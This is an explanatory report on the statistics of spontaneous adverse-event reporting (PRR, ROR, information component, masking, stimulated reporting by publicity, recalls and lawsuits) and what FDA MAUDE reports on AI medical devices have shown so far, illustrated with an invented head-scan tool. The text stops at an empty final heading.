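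*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) cites a check of 100 published disproportionality studies. Many of them overstated the evidence for a causal link or misused disproportionality ratios to compare the safety of different drugs. The paper recommends using the ratios to decide which reports experts should read first.

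### Why analysts shrink small counts

Another device might have only one report in the same database, coded "missed finding". All of its reports then describe missed findings, so its PRR is 50. A list sorted by PRR would put this one report far above the head-scan tool's twelve. A large database contains thousands of high PRRs that arise by chance in this way.

The information component (IC) reduces the problem. It starts from the number of reports one would expect if product and event had nothing to do with each other:

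E = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + c + d) = 60 × 212 ÷ 10,060 = 1.26

The tool has 12 reports where 1.26 would be expected, a ratio of 9.5. The IC adds a half to both numbers and takes the logarithm to base 2, so that each extra point means a doubling:

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5 ÷ 1.76) = 2.8

Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues give this version of the formula in *Toward multimodal signal detection of adverse drug reactions*. Without the added halves, the result for the twelve reports would be 3.2. The halves change that ratio only a little, but for the device with a single report and an expected count of 0.02, they reduce the ratio from about 50 to 2.9. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a ratio toward 1 (no association) when it is based on few reports.

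The empirical Bayes score, or EBGM, does the same thing with a variable amount of shrinkage. It pulls each observed-to-expected ratio toward 1 by an amount that depends on how widely the ratios vary across all the product and event pairs in the database, so an analyst can't calculate the score from the four counts in the table alone.

| Measure | Usual threshold for a signal | Head-scan tool |
|---|---|---|
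| PRR | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-square statistic of at least 4 | 10 (chi-square about 85) |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least 3 reports | 12.25 (lower limit 6.4) |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 2.8 (lower limit 1.9) |
| Empirical Bayes score | Lower 90% limit of at least 2 | Depends on the rest of the database |

The head-scan tool easily passes the three measures that can be calculated from the table. The device with one report fails all three, because it has too few reports for the PRR and ROR rules and the lower limit of its IC is about −2.3.

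These thresholds are conventions, and they matter more than the choice of measure. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the measures can perform similarly overall if analysts set suitable thresholds. A low threshold produces more false signals than anyone has time to investigate, and a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real harms.

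### When does under-reporting cancel out?

People sometimes defend these ratios on the grounds that under-reporting affects both sides equally. That is true only under certain conditions, which a little algebra makes clear. Let A, B, C and D be the numbers of events that really happened in the four cells of the table, and r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ the reporting rates in those cells. The database then holds a = r₁A, b = r₂B, c = r₃C and d = r₄D, and so

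ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = [(A × D) ÷ (B × C)] × [(r₁ × r₄) ÷ (r₂ × r₃)]

The last bracket is the distortion from under-reporting. If all four reporting rates are equal, at 6% or any other figure, the bracket equals 1 and under-reporting cancels out.

The bracket is 1 whenever r₁ ÷ r₂ = r₃ ÷ r₄, even if r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ are not all equal. The head-scan tool's users could report everything half as often as other people, and everybody could report missed findings less often than crashes, without changing the ROR. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, likewise expect differences specific to a product, or to a kind of event, to cancel out.

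The PRR requires a stricter condition. The share of missed findings among the tool's reports is r₁A ÷ (r₁A + r₂B), which equals the true share, A ÷ (A + B), only if r₁ = r₂. An analyst can therefore be sure the PRR is undistorted only if missed findings and other events have the same reporting rate within each product, though the looser condition is nearly enough if missed findings are rare for every product.

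Neither ratio can correct for people being unusually likely or unlikely to report one kind of event for one product. If a maker adds an on-screen button for reporting missed findings, and the reporting rate for those events alone rises from 6% to 18%, the ROR triples. A tool with an ordinary record would go from an ROR of 1 to an ROR of 3.

Clinical AI probably breaks the condition in the other direction too, because a missed bleed is easier to notice than an omission from a scribe's note. Suppose hospitals report 18% of the findings that image-reading tools miss, 2% of the facts that a scribe leaves out and 6% of all other errors, and the database uses the same code for missed findings and omitted facts. An analyst comparing the scribe with the image-reading tools would then calculate an ROR of 1 when the true ROR was 9.

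### How one product can hide another

Now suppose that a competing product adds 5,000 "missed finding" reports to the database. The head-scan tool's own 60 reports do not change. But the other devices now have 5,200 such reports out of 15,000, or 35%, and the PRR becomes

0.20 ÷ 0.347 = 0.58

The ROR falls to 0.47 and the IC to −0.8, so a tool that had exceeded every threshold now seems to have fewer missed findings than expected. This effect is called masking.

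A lawsuit, a burst of publicity or an unusually careful manufacturer could produce such a flood of reports. If the maker of a rival tool with the same 2,700 misses a year reported each one separately as a malfunction, it would add 5,400 reports in two years. The more careful company would then look worse than its competitor, and its reports would hide the competitor's signal.

Masking has delayed real signals for drugs. Fusaroli and colleagues looked at venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, in the World Health Organization's global database of reports. The combination did not stand out until 2010, because the database held so many reports of rhabdomyolysis with statins, a well-known cause. In 2003 there were 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine, fewer than the 23 expected. When the researchers removed the statin reports, 14 remained,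 more than the 6 then expected, and the signal appeared seven years earlier.

The distortion can affect a whole database. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of drugs and bone death, included 34 control drugs that should have had RORs near 1, but their median ROR was 0.16. Removing the reports on two groups of heavily reported drugs raised it to 0.38, and removing a third group raised it only to 0.44.

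Serious masking is generally uncommon in large databases and mainly affects events that people seldom report, according to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*. That is not very reassuring for AI, because a comparison restricted to AI tools would use a small set of reports and some of the codes would be rare. In the invented example, the cause is easy to find because one product supplies 96% of all "missed finding" reports, and leaving it out brings the PRR back to 10. Masking is harder to undo when many products each contribute a small share of the reports.

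### How well do the methods find known drug harms?

Researchers test these methods on lists of drug and event pairs, some of them accepted harms and the rest controls that probably have no connection. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen accepted harm higher than a randomly chosen control. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

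Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues started with a list of 165 real harms and 234 controls, then dropped some doubtful controls. The FDA's database of drug reports alone gave an AUC of about 0.78. Adding insurance claims and search engine logs raised it to 0.87. These figures are probably too high, because doctors already knew about the harms, and well-known harms attract reports.

Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, made the test more realistic. They took 62 harms that the FDA had added to drug labels during 2013, and 75 controls, and calculated the empirical Bayes scores from the reports available at earlier dates. The AUC was 0.81 with data up to the autumn of 2013, and 0.70 with data up to the end of 2007, about five years before the label changes.

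Their results also show that a threshold can miss many real harms. Even in 2013, the median score for the real harms was 1.65. The usual rule requires the lower limit of the score to reach 2, and that limit is always below the score, so at least half of the real harms would have been missed. The median harm had 17 reports by then, so a shortage of reports was not the only reason.

*Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, which covered 69 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. The standard IC detected 50.1% of the harms on the study's list, and 16.1% of its signals were correct, so experts would have investigated about six signals for each listed harm they found. Some of the signals counted as false may be real harms that the labels did not yet mention. The paper's own method,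 which also uses reports of medically similar events, detected 57.0% of the listed harms and found harms more than five months earlier, but only 14.5% of its signals were correct.

Performance also depends on the kind of harm. In *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination*, the standard empirical Bayes score had an AUC of 0.69 for sudden kidney failure but only 0.58 for heart attack, not much better than guessing. Cutroneo and colleagues say that reports work best for rare events that drugs often cause, and that health records are better for studying common ones such as heart disease. Late diagnoses are closer to the common kind, so the lower figure may be a better guide to how well these methods could work for clinical AI.

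A low score does not show that a product is safe either. Fusaroli and colleagues give the example of the asthma drug montelukast and photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light. The global database has 31 reports of this reaction with the drug, fewer than the 37 expected, so there is no statistical warning. But experts identified the harm in 2009 from just 16 reports. In four of those cases the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of the four it came back when the patient started again.

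Reading individual reports could be even more productive for AI than for drugs. Giving a patient a suspect drug again is risky, but a manufacturer can safely rerun a stored scan through the same version of the software. If the tool misses the bleed again, the manufacturer has confirmed the error from one report. Rerunning the scan can't show whether the miss harmed the patient.

### What happens when the product is a device?

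There is much less evidence for devices. Lagakos and DuMouchel discussed disproportionality analysis for devices in *Safe Medical Devices for Children* (2006), and *Medical device active surveillance of spontaneous reports* (2020) reviewed the methods researchers had tried on MAUDE and similar sources. But there seems to be no device benchmark comparable to the lists of known drug harms, so nobody can say what share of real device problems a PRR would find.

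Researchers at Tel Aviv University traced 93 FDA safety communications about devices from 2011 to 2019 and found that direct reports had triggered 47% of them, according to MedTech Dive. The figure doesn't show whether statistical analysis drew attention to those reports or somebody simply read them.

The catheter reports are a good example of a device signal. Strokes and related events appear in 40.2% of the reports on one system, Varipulse, and in 6.7% of those on the other three combined, which gives a PRR of about 6. Varipulse has 162 such reports, too many for chance to plausibly explain the difference. Segar and colleagues did not calculate this ratio, and they warn that the percentages are not rates per procedure.

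Part of the difference comes from what else people reported. Malfunctions account for 27% of the Varipulse reports and 70% of those on PulseSelect, a competing system. Excluding malfunction reports lowers the ratio from 6 to between 3 and 4. That is still a reason to investigate, but neither ratio measures the number of strokes per procedure, which is the same whether or not those reports are included.

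### What would reports on AI have to contain?

Disproportionality analysis needs a code for what went wrong. Drug databases take these codes from a standard international dictionary of medical terms. Segar and colleagues instead searched the free text of the catheter reports for keywords, and 39.6% of the reports did not fit any of their eleven categories. A code such as "software problem" could mean a missed finding, a false alarm, an invented statement, an omission or a wrong recommendation, and codes for AI would have to distinguish at least these.

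Codes can also be too narrow. Suppose reporters split the head-scan tool's twelve reports evenly across four codes, such as "missed finding", "false negative", "failure to alert" and "delayed diagnosis", and the other 200 reports are split the same way. Each code then has three reports for the tool. The PRR for each is still 10, but the lower limit of the IC drops from 1.9 to about 0.05, barely above the threshold. Very broad codes can hide a signal by grouping different problems together. In the global drug database, efalizumab did not stand out for nerve disorders as a group, with 23 reports where 16 were expected, but it did for one specific type of nerve damage, with 10 reports where 2 were expected.

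The reports must also identify the product and its version. Brand and manufacturer names were enough to assign all but 15 of the 6,930 catheter reports to a system, but they would not be enough for AI, because an update can change how a tool behaves without changing its name. Suppose a long-established tool has 600 reports, of which 12, or 2%, concern missed findings. Its PRR measured against the 10,000 reports on other devices is 1, so an analyst who has only the brand name would see nothing unusual. But if 10 of the 12 came from the latest version, which has only 40 reports, the PRR for that version is about 13.

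Duplicate records of an event matter more when the counts are small. If the head-scan tool's twelve reports described only four events, each reported by three people, and there were no other duplicates, the PRR would be 3.8 instead of 10.

The hardest choice is the comparison group. Most of the other devices in the invented database are products such as beds and infusion pumps, which cannot miss a finding on a scan. Any image-reading tool would have a high PRR compared with them, even if it performed exactly as labeled. The PRR of 10 may therefore reflect only the fact that the product reads images.

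Comparing the tool only with other image-reading AI removes that problem but can create others, because one product can dominate a smaller group. In the study of ADHD drugs in children, a single drug accounted for 51.3% of the comparison pool, and the signals depended on which comparison the researchers chose. The patients may also differ. Insulin had 167 reports of stroke where 114 were expected when compared with all other drugs, but 81 where 166 were expected when compared only with other drugs for diabetes, a disease that itself raises the risk of stroke. A head-scan tool used only in major trauma centers could look dangerous for the same reason. Cutroneo and colleagues advise starting with the whole database and using narrower groups as a check, which seems sensible for AI as long as nobody treats the first result as evidence of a fault.

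A narrow comparison group also hides any harm that its members share. The European Medicines Agency's guideline assumes that most of the comparison products do not cause the event. Suppose instead that five head-scan tools all miss small bleeds near the base of the skull, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same public collection of scans. Each tool has 60 reports, 12 of them for missed findings, so each has a PRR of exactly 1 when compared with the other four. If all five then got worse and each received 12 more reports of missed findings, these would rise from 20% to 33% of each tool's reports, but every PRR would still be 1.

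Chest-scan tools might make a better comparison, since they can also miss findings but would not share a fault specific to head scans. But a high ratio could still mean that bleeds are harder to detect than chest diseases, or that radiologists are more willing to report a missed bleed. Someone has to count the bleeds in the scans all five tools analyzed to find out whether they all miss too many.

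## How do publicity, recalls and lawsuits distort the reports?

News coverage can distort disproportionality ratios because it can make people more likely to report one kind of event for one product. Suppose an image-reading device has 100 reports in a year, 2 of them for a "missed finding". The share in the rest of the database is also 2%, so the device's PRR is 1. A newspaper then describes a patient whose bleed the device missed. Over the next year hospitals are six times as likely to report that error, and they report everything else as before. The device is no worse, but it now has 12 reports of missed findings and 98 others:

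PRR = (12 ÷ 110) ÷ 0.02 = 5.5

A rise from 2 reports to 12, which most analysts would treat as a signal, can occur without any increase in missed findings if hospitals start reporting a larger share of them. If hospitals reported 6% of missed findings in the first year, that year's 2 reports came from about 33 misses. At a reporting rate of 36%, the same number of misses would produce 12 reports.

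A sixfold difference in reporting rates is plausible. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Adverse Event Reporting by Numbers* (2008) describes an estimate of the share of muscle breakdown cases that were reported for different statins, a group of cholesterol drugs. The estimate was 30% for one statin, which its maker eventually recalled, and 5% for the least-reported statin. A second analysis, with different assumptions, put the figures at 20% and 4%.

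### Stimulated reporting, notoriety bias and the Weber effect

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, a warning, a recall or a lawsuit rather than by more harm. Notoriety bias is narrower, in that people are more likely to recognize and report a particular event with a product because they have heard that the product causes it. The difference matters because a rise in one kind of report distorts the ratios, while an equal rise in all of a product's reports cancels out. Cutroneo and colleagues treat the two as the same.

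Notoriety bias can produce a signal for a harm that does not exist. Up to 1998, the World Health Organization's global database held one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper claimed a link, there were 42 reports, compared with an expected 0.4, according to Fusaroli and colleagues. Reports of autism with other vaccines also became more frequent than expected.

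In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how British reports on a group of painkillers peaked around the end of each drug's second year on sale and then fell, a pattern now called the Weber effect. People now often cite it as a general rule, but Weber attributed the fall to fewer reports of mild reactions and wrote that doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate. British doctors also had instructions at the time to watch new drugs especially closely for two years.

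Recent American data mostly do not show the peak. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, examined 334,984 reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters, then stayed level for the rest of the four years studied. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year, only six had a significant one. The researchers had no figures on use, so reports per patient may still have fallen, but they cite an FDA study that accounted for use and also found no Weber effect. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a European study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found the peak for only one of them.

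Staff may stop reporting misses that they have come to expect, so a fall in reports two years after a hospital buys an AI tool is weak evidence that the tool has improved.

### How much do warnings change reporting?

The broadest test found that FDA alerts had almost no effect on reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied alerts about 100 drugs. For the 43 drugs with a long enough history, they also picked a sham alert date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half from the six months before the date to the six months after it for 7 of the 43 real dates and 7 of the sham ones.

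Reports of the harms named in the alerts seemed to grow less after real alerts than after sham ones. Over a year, the median change was a 5% fall after real alerts and a 59% rise after sham ones. But the year after each sham alert was also the year before the real one. Suppose reports of a harm climb from 10 to 16 in the year before an alert, perhaps because of the same worries that led the FDA to issue it, and then stay at 16. The comparison would show a 60% rise after the sham alert and no change after the real one, even if reports would have dropped back to 10 without the real alert. A company that analyzes this database funded the study and employed most of the authors, so it had an interest in showing that the data are reliable.

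Some of the drugs were clear exceptions, with a large rise in reports of the harm named in the alert. Hoffman and colleagues list these drugs in a supplement, and the harms were mostly to the heart or blood vessels.

Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting*, also found mixed results, using a different method. For each of 16 FDA warnings, they compared the share of the drug's reports that described the named harm in the two years before the warning with the share in the year after. The share rose substantially after four warnings, rose slightly after three and did not change significantly after seven. They could not evaluate the other two. The largest increase was in reports of bladder cancer with the diabetes drug pioglitazone, from 63 in the two years before the warning to 1,351 in the year after.

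French researchers tested how four safety alerts affected disproportionality. Before an alert about pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, the national database had no reports of heart valve disease with it. Afterwards there were 63, and five of those patients had developed the disease before the alert. After the statin cerivastatin was withdrawn, the ROR for muscle breakdown with the other statins rose from 5.8 to 9.4, although the confidence intervals overlap. For tuberculosis with infliximab, an arthritis drug, the ROR fell, but it was based on two reports before the alert and seven after.

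Publicity can also greatly increase reports without changing the reporting odds ratios much. In March 2007 a Dutch television program with about two million viewers questioned the safety of statins, and a follow-up told viewers where to report side effects. Patients sent 251 reports about statins in four months, up from 30 in the previous four. In *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (2009), van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between these ratios before and after the program. Of the complaints the program named, only muscle and joint pain became a significantly larger share of statin reports.

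The correlation is somewhat reassuring, but it would have been a perfect 1 even if every ROR had doubled. Memory problems, which the program also mentioned, rose from 4 of 154 reports to 16 of 251. Their share more than doubled, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

Lawyers' advertising may have little immediate effect on the number of reports. Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, analyzed 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs that lawyers had targeted in television advertisements. Over one year, the number of reports had no significant relationship with the volume of advertising, but it rose with FDA safety actions, news coverage and Google searches. However, Moore and colleagues note that reports from lawsuits usually arrive months or years later, so a one-year study would miss many of them.

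These results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. An alert can increase reports of one harm without much changing a drug's total, or increase the total without changing the ratios. The choice of drugs also affects the results. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the earlier studies that found stimulated reporting had mostly examined a single drug or group of drugs, and researchers are more likely to pick a drug that has been in the news. A routine label change may get no coverage. Most warnings probably have little effect on reporting, though a few have a large one, so an analyst can't apply a standard correction after every warning.

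### The Philips recall

In June 2021 Philips recalled breathing machines, most of them for people with sleep apnea, because the foam that muffled their noise could break down. Between 2011 and April 2021 the company had sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the foam, none of which described an injury or death. From April 2021 to September 2023 the FDA received more than 116,000, including 561 reports of deaths, according to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024).

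The foam can't have started failing a thousand times as often in the month Philips announced the problem. Some of the new reports must describe older breakdowns that nobody had noticed or reported, so the 30 early reports undercounted the breakdowns. Others probably describe illnesses that the machines did not cause. The reported injuries include cancer, pneumonia, asthma and headaches, all of which are common. If a million people used such a machine and 1 in 200 of them developed cancer each year for unrelated reasons, 5,000 users a year could reasonably report a cancer diagnosis after hearing about the recall.

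Philips (2022) summarizes two patient studies, neither of which found a higher risk of cancer among users of Philips machines than among users of other brands. One included 1,220 Philips users, and the other included 1,648 and had a median follow-up of 7.2 years. The studies make a large increase in cancer unlikely, but they are too small to rule out a slight one, and they did not address asthma or headaches.

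The share of reports that involved deaths also rose, from about 1 in 840 between May and July 2022 to about 1 in 63 between July and September 2023, two years after the recall. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the machines had become thirteen times as deadly.

### The Essure lawsuits

Essure was a permanent contraceptive implant that Bayer sold in the United States. FDA received 73,678 reports about it from its approval in November 2002 to the end of 2024, according to the agency's *Problems Reported with Essure*. Only about 14,900 arrived before 2017. The most reports came in 2020, when the implant was no longer available.

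| Year | Reports | Share that cited litigation | Reports that did not (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,854 | 73% | 3,200 |
| 2018 | 6,000 | 73% | 1,600 |
| 2019 | 15,083 | 95% | 800 |
| 2020 | 16,086 | 91% | 1,400 |
| 2021 | 3,701 | 63% | 1,400 |
| 2022 | 1,606 | 44% | 900 |
| 2023 | 3,626 | 76% | 900 |
| 2024 | 803 | 27% | 600 |

Without the lawsuit reports, the peak in 2019 and 2020 disappears. In 2020 and 2021, Bayer sent the FDA another 57,802 events it had found in social media posts received through the litigation. Most of the events with a known date happened in or before 2016. Some of the 57,802 probably repeat earlier reports, but the posts contain too little detail to tell which.

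A late report can still be true. Most reports about the Essure implant between 2013 and 2015 came from women who had it, before the company's own reports became the majority. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, describes an analysis of more than 5,000 complaints to Essure's original maker. The analysis concluded that the maker should have reported 24% of the complaints to the FDA but had reported only 5.5%, less than a quarter of the required number. The analysis was part of the litigation, so it isn't neutral evidence, but if it is even roughly right, many of the later reports covered problems that had gone unreported.

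The reports are of only limited use in separating real injuries from noise. Of the 2017 and 2018 reports, 85% mentioned removal of the implant, but two-thirds of those did not include how the patient fared afterwards. Of the rest, 88% described symptoms that went away or improved. That fits with the implant having caused the symptoms, but women who felt better after removal may also have been more likely to say so.

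### What can analysts do about it?

Researchers often list stimulated reporting as a limitation but don't address it further. Gopannagari, Achuta and colleagues (2026), in *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, did this for 33 MAUDE reports on a blood pressure treatment. With so few reports, one news story could have changed the results. Others rely on a minimum count. *Signals of disproportionate reporting of events supposedly attributable to COVID-19 vaccines*, a Brazilian study, treats a minimum of three reports as protection against notoriety bias. But publicity increases the number of reports, so a device affected by it can still meet the minimum. The invented device, with twelve reports, would meet it.

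A better approach is to split the series at the trigger. For the invented device, the PRR is 1 before the newspaper story and 5.5 after it, so the signal depends entirely on the later reports. Splitting the series leaves less data for each period, however. If the rest of the database has 10,000 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the earlier PRR runs from about 0.25 to 4, because it is based on only two reports. The earlier year's data therefore can't rule out a fault that was there all along. Sorting reports by event date instead of report date also helps, but the event date is often missing. Only 60% of the Essure removal reports gave the removal date.

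Analysts can also separate reports by who sent them. After the Dutch program, health professionals' reports on statins showed no peak like the one in patients' reports, so a signal that appeared in both would have been more convincing. Reports prompted by lawsuits are harder to isolate. More than 10,000 people sued over pioglitazone and bladder cancer, but Moore and colleagues found only two reports from the year after the warning with a litigation code, so filtering by that code would have left nearly all of the 1,351 reports in place. A filter works much better for Essure, but it also discards the reports of injured women who went to a lawyer.

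Sometimes a cluster of reports is easy to spot. The cancer drug docetaxel had 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, when 101 were expected. Fusaroli and colleagues found that 95% of these reports listed the same seven complaints, a combination that appeared only six other times in the global database. When they removed every report with that combination, 67 anhedonia reports remained, fewer than the 97 expected. This method works only when the reports are nearly identical.

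Another check is to compare the product with similar ones that were not in the news. If reports of missed findings also rise for rival head-scan tools, publicity about AI in general is a likely explanation. But the rivals may also be affected, either because they share the fault or because publicity about the product increased reports about them, as publicity about one vaccine did for others.

Finally, a sensitivity analysis estimates how much extra reporting would explain the signal. The invented device has an ROR of 6 after the story. If publicity doubled the reporting rate for missed findings, the ROR without publicity would be 3, and if it quadrupled the rate, 1.5. Only a sixfold increase would remove the signal completely. Nobody knows the true multiplier, but if people reported 6% of errors before the story, the rate can rise about seventeenfold at most, to 100%. Duplicates, mistaken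 reports and a backlog of old cases can still push the count higher.

### What would trigger reports on AI?

No one seems to have measured stimulated reporting for clinical AI, so the drug and device cases are the best guide. Press investigations, recalls, lawsuits and requests for reports, such as ECRI's, could all cause it. A request that covers every kind of problem with AI tools may leave the ratios roughly unchanged. But a request specifically for wrong or misleading outputs will raise reports of missed findings without raising reports of crashes, which will make AI tools look worse in any comparison with other devices.

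New legal duties can have a similar effect. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a German study of ADHD drugs, attributes a rise in reports between 2017 and 2018 mainly to a change in what companies had to forward to the European database. If reports on AI rise after a new rule takes effect, the rule will probably be the main cause.

Publicity may be more useful for AI than for drugs, because many AI errors go unreported when nobody suspects the software. A radiologist who has read about missed bleeds may check what the tool did the next time a diagnosis is late. Suppose coverage raised the reporting rate for the fictional head-scan tool from 6% to 36%. Its 100 harmful errors a year would then produce 36 reports instead of 6, giving the maker 30 more cases to investigate. But anyone who assumed the reporting rate was still 6% would wrongly conclude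 that the tool now made 600 harmful errors a year.

The opposite mistake, dismissing a real increase as an effect of publicity, could be worse. If a faulty update raised harmful errors to 600 a year and the reporting rate stayed at 6%, there would also be 36 reports. A newspaper might well cover the story, and the maker could then blame the coverage for the increase. Similarly, Moore and colleagues note that mass lawsuits may mean lawyers found many people with credible evidence of harm. A rise in reports after a warning doesn't prove the warning right, either. Reports of cancer with insulin glargine went from 73 in two years to 154 in one year after a 2009 FDA advisory, but in 2011 the agency called the evidence inconclusive.

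Comparing reports by software version can help show whether publicity or a faulty update caused the rise. If half of the scans still went through the old version, publicity alone would produce about 18 of the 36 reports from each version, while a faulty update would produce about 33 from the new version and 3 from the old. The maker can make this comparison only if it knows which version each hospital was running. It needs to do so quickly because, at 600 harmful errors a year, wrongly attributing the rise to publicity for three months would mean about 125 more harmful errors than usual.

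## What have the reports on AI devices shown so far?

Few of the reports filed on AI devices concern the AI itself. The first systematic analysis came out in 2023 and covered 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021. Sebin and Sebin (2026) note in *From model failure to system harm* that 16% of these reports described harm and 4% described near misses. But 184 of the 266 were about one model of mammography machine, mostly because parts broke, moved unexpectedly or stopped mid-scan. Only 25 reports, or 9%, described a wrong result from an algorithm.

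The researchers also sorted the reports by cause. In 82% the device captured no data or bad data, usually for a mechanical reason. Another 11% involved faults inside the device's software, and 7% involved problems with how people used the device. Ten of the 18 use problems hurt a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. In five cases, people who were having a heart attack got a normal reading from a home heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. One of them put off seeking help because of the reading.

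The reporting rules probably explain part of that fourfold difference. Manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they normally have to report a user's mistake only if someone is seriously hurt, so harmless mistakes seldom reach MAUDE.

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, assessed whether the AI had contributed to the problem in each of 429 reports. It may have contributed in 108 (25%), and another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. If the AI was involved in every unclear case, the share of reports with a possible AI contribution would rise to 60%.

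For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania linked 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023 to MAUDE. They found 489 reports of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The reports concerned only 36 devices, so 95% of the devices had none. The researchers also read the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. The summaries gave no safety assessment results for 72% of devices and reported sensitivity for only 24%. A hospital that suspects its device is missing too many cases may therefore have no published figure to compare it with.

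### Two products supply most of the reports

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed critique in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a list of 823 AI devices. Most of the reports were about two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275). The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product codes account for only 82%. Radiology triage software, the category that would include the fictional head-scan tool, had two reports.

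Two products account for 63% of the reports, but Babic and colleagues are careful not to call them unsafe. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used the products. The concentration is still a statistical problem, because reports about these two products could easily mask a signal from a third.

Reports on AI devices were also less complete than reports on devices in general:

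| Field | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from device reports overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Some of the gap may come from the glucose monitor, whose users are patients at home. In one report, the maker noted that the user refused to troubleshoot the problem with its staff. In another, repeated attempts to reach the user failed.

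The event type can mislead too. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, and in each case the family member who contacted the company did not blame the device. Babic and colleagues also object to a report that HeartFlow, which calculates blood flow from heart scans, classed as an injury. A patient received a false negative result in January 2019, later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst, not the software. But "injury" seems a reasonable label, because Part 803 covers user error as well as malfunction and the wrong result may well have delayed treatment. The database has no field to show that a person made the mistake.

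A more serious objection is that reports describe one patient at a time, while some errors can be seen only across many patients. If a tool gave each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them had it, its estimates would be far too high, but no single case would give anyone a reason to file a report.

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to tell the FDA every quarter if they have significantly changed a tool's training data or if the conditions of its use have changed. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results, and the FDA could ask for results by demographic group. They also suggest labels like those on food, describing the patients whose data the manufacturer used to train and test the tool.

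Quarterly updates would help with changes the maker knows about, but they would not have revealed the effect of the mammography update that Rotalinti and colleagues describe unless the AI's maker had been measuring the recall rate. Another suggestion is to have someone independent investigate serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would make the database more accurate but delay the reports. If the fictional tool made 100 harmful errors a year, about eight more patients would be injured during each month of investigation.

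### Why the counts differ

The newest count comes from a Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on the 1,357 products then on the FDA's AI list. That is roughly 1 in 7,000 of all device reports, which number over two million a year.

| Analysis | Reports on AI devices | What they concerned |
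|---|---|---|
| First analysis, 2023 | 266 | 25 described an algorithm's error |
| Handley and colleagues, 2024 | 429 | 108 possibly involved the AI |
| University of Pennsylvania, 2025 | 489 | 458 were malfunctions |
| Babic and colleagues, 2025 | 943 | 594 came from two products |
| Reuters, 2026 | At least 1,401 | At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming |

The middle column can't be read as a trend because the periods overlap and each team drew up its own list of devices and searched for them in its own way. The 2023 analysis left out blood glucose meters that only passed readings to separate software, while a glucose monitor accounts for 29% of Babic and colleagues' reports. The 2023 analysis also dropped five devices because nothing confirmed that they used machine learning. One of the five had 11,848 search results, about 45 times as many as all the reports in the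 analysis, so including it would have changed every percentage.

Teams have to make such decisions because the databases rarely identify which devices use AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not tag devices as AI, mainly because the standard naming systems for devices, including the one the EU uses, have no terms for it. The FDA compiles a separate AI list by hand, and Ong and colleagues doubt that every device on it belongs there. In many countries the maker decides whether to describe a product as AI, and that decision may depend on what appeals to investors and customers.

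To find reports on AI devices, the team started with products it already knew, looked up their product codes, and screened other devices with the same codes. It then adapted the search to each database. Automated text analysis was not accurate enough, so people had to read the reports. A product may also have different names in different countries, and the British register of devices does not disclose product names. An outside researcher might therefore never connect reports on the same tool from different countries.

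### What recalls add

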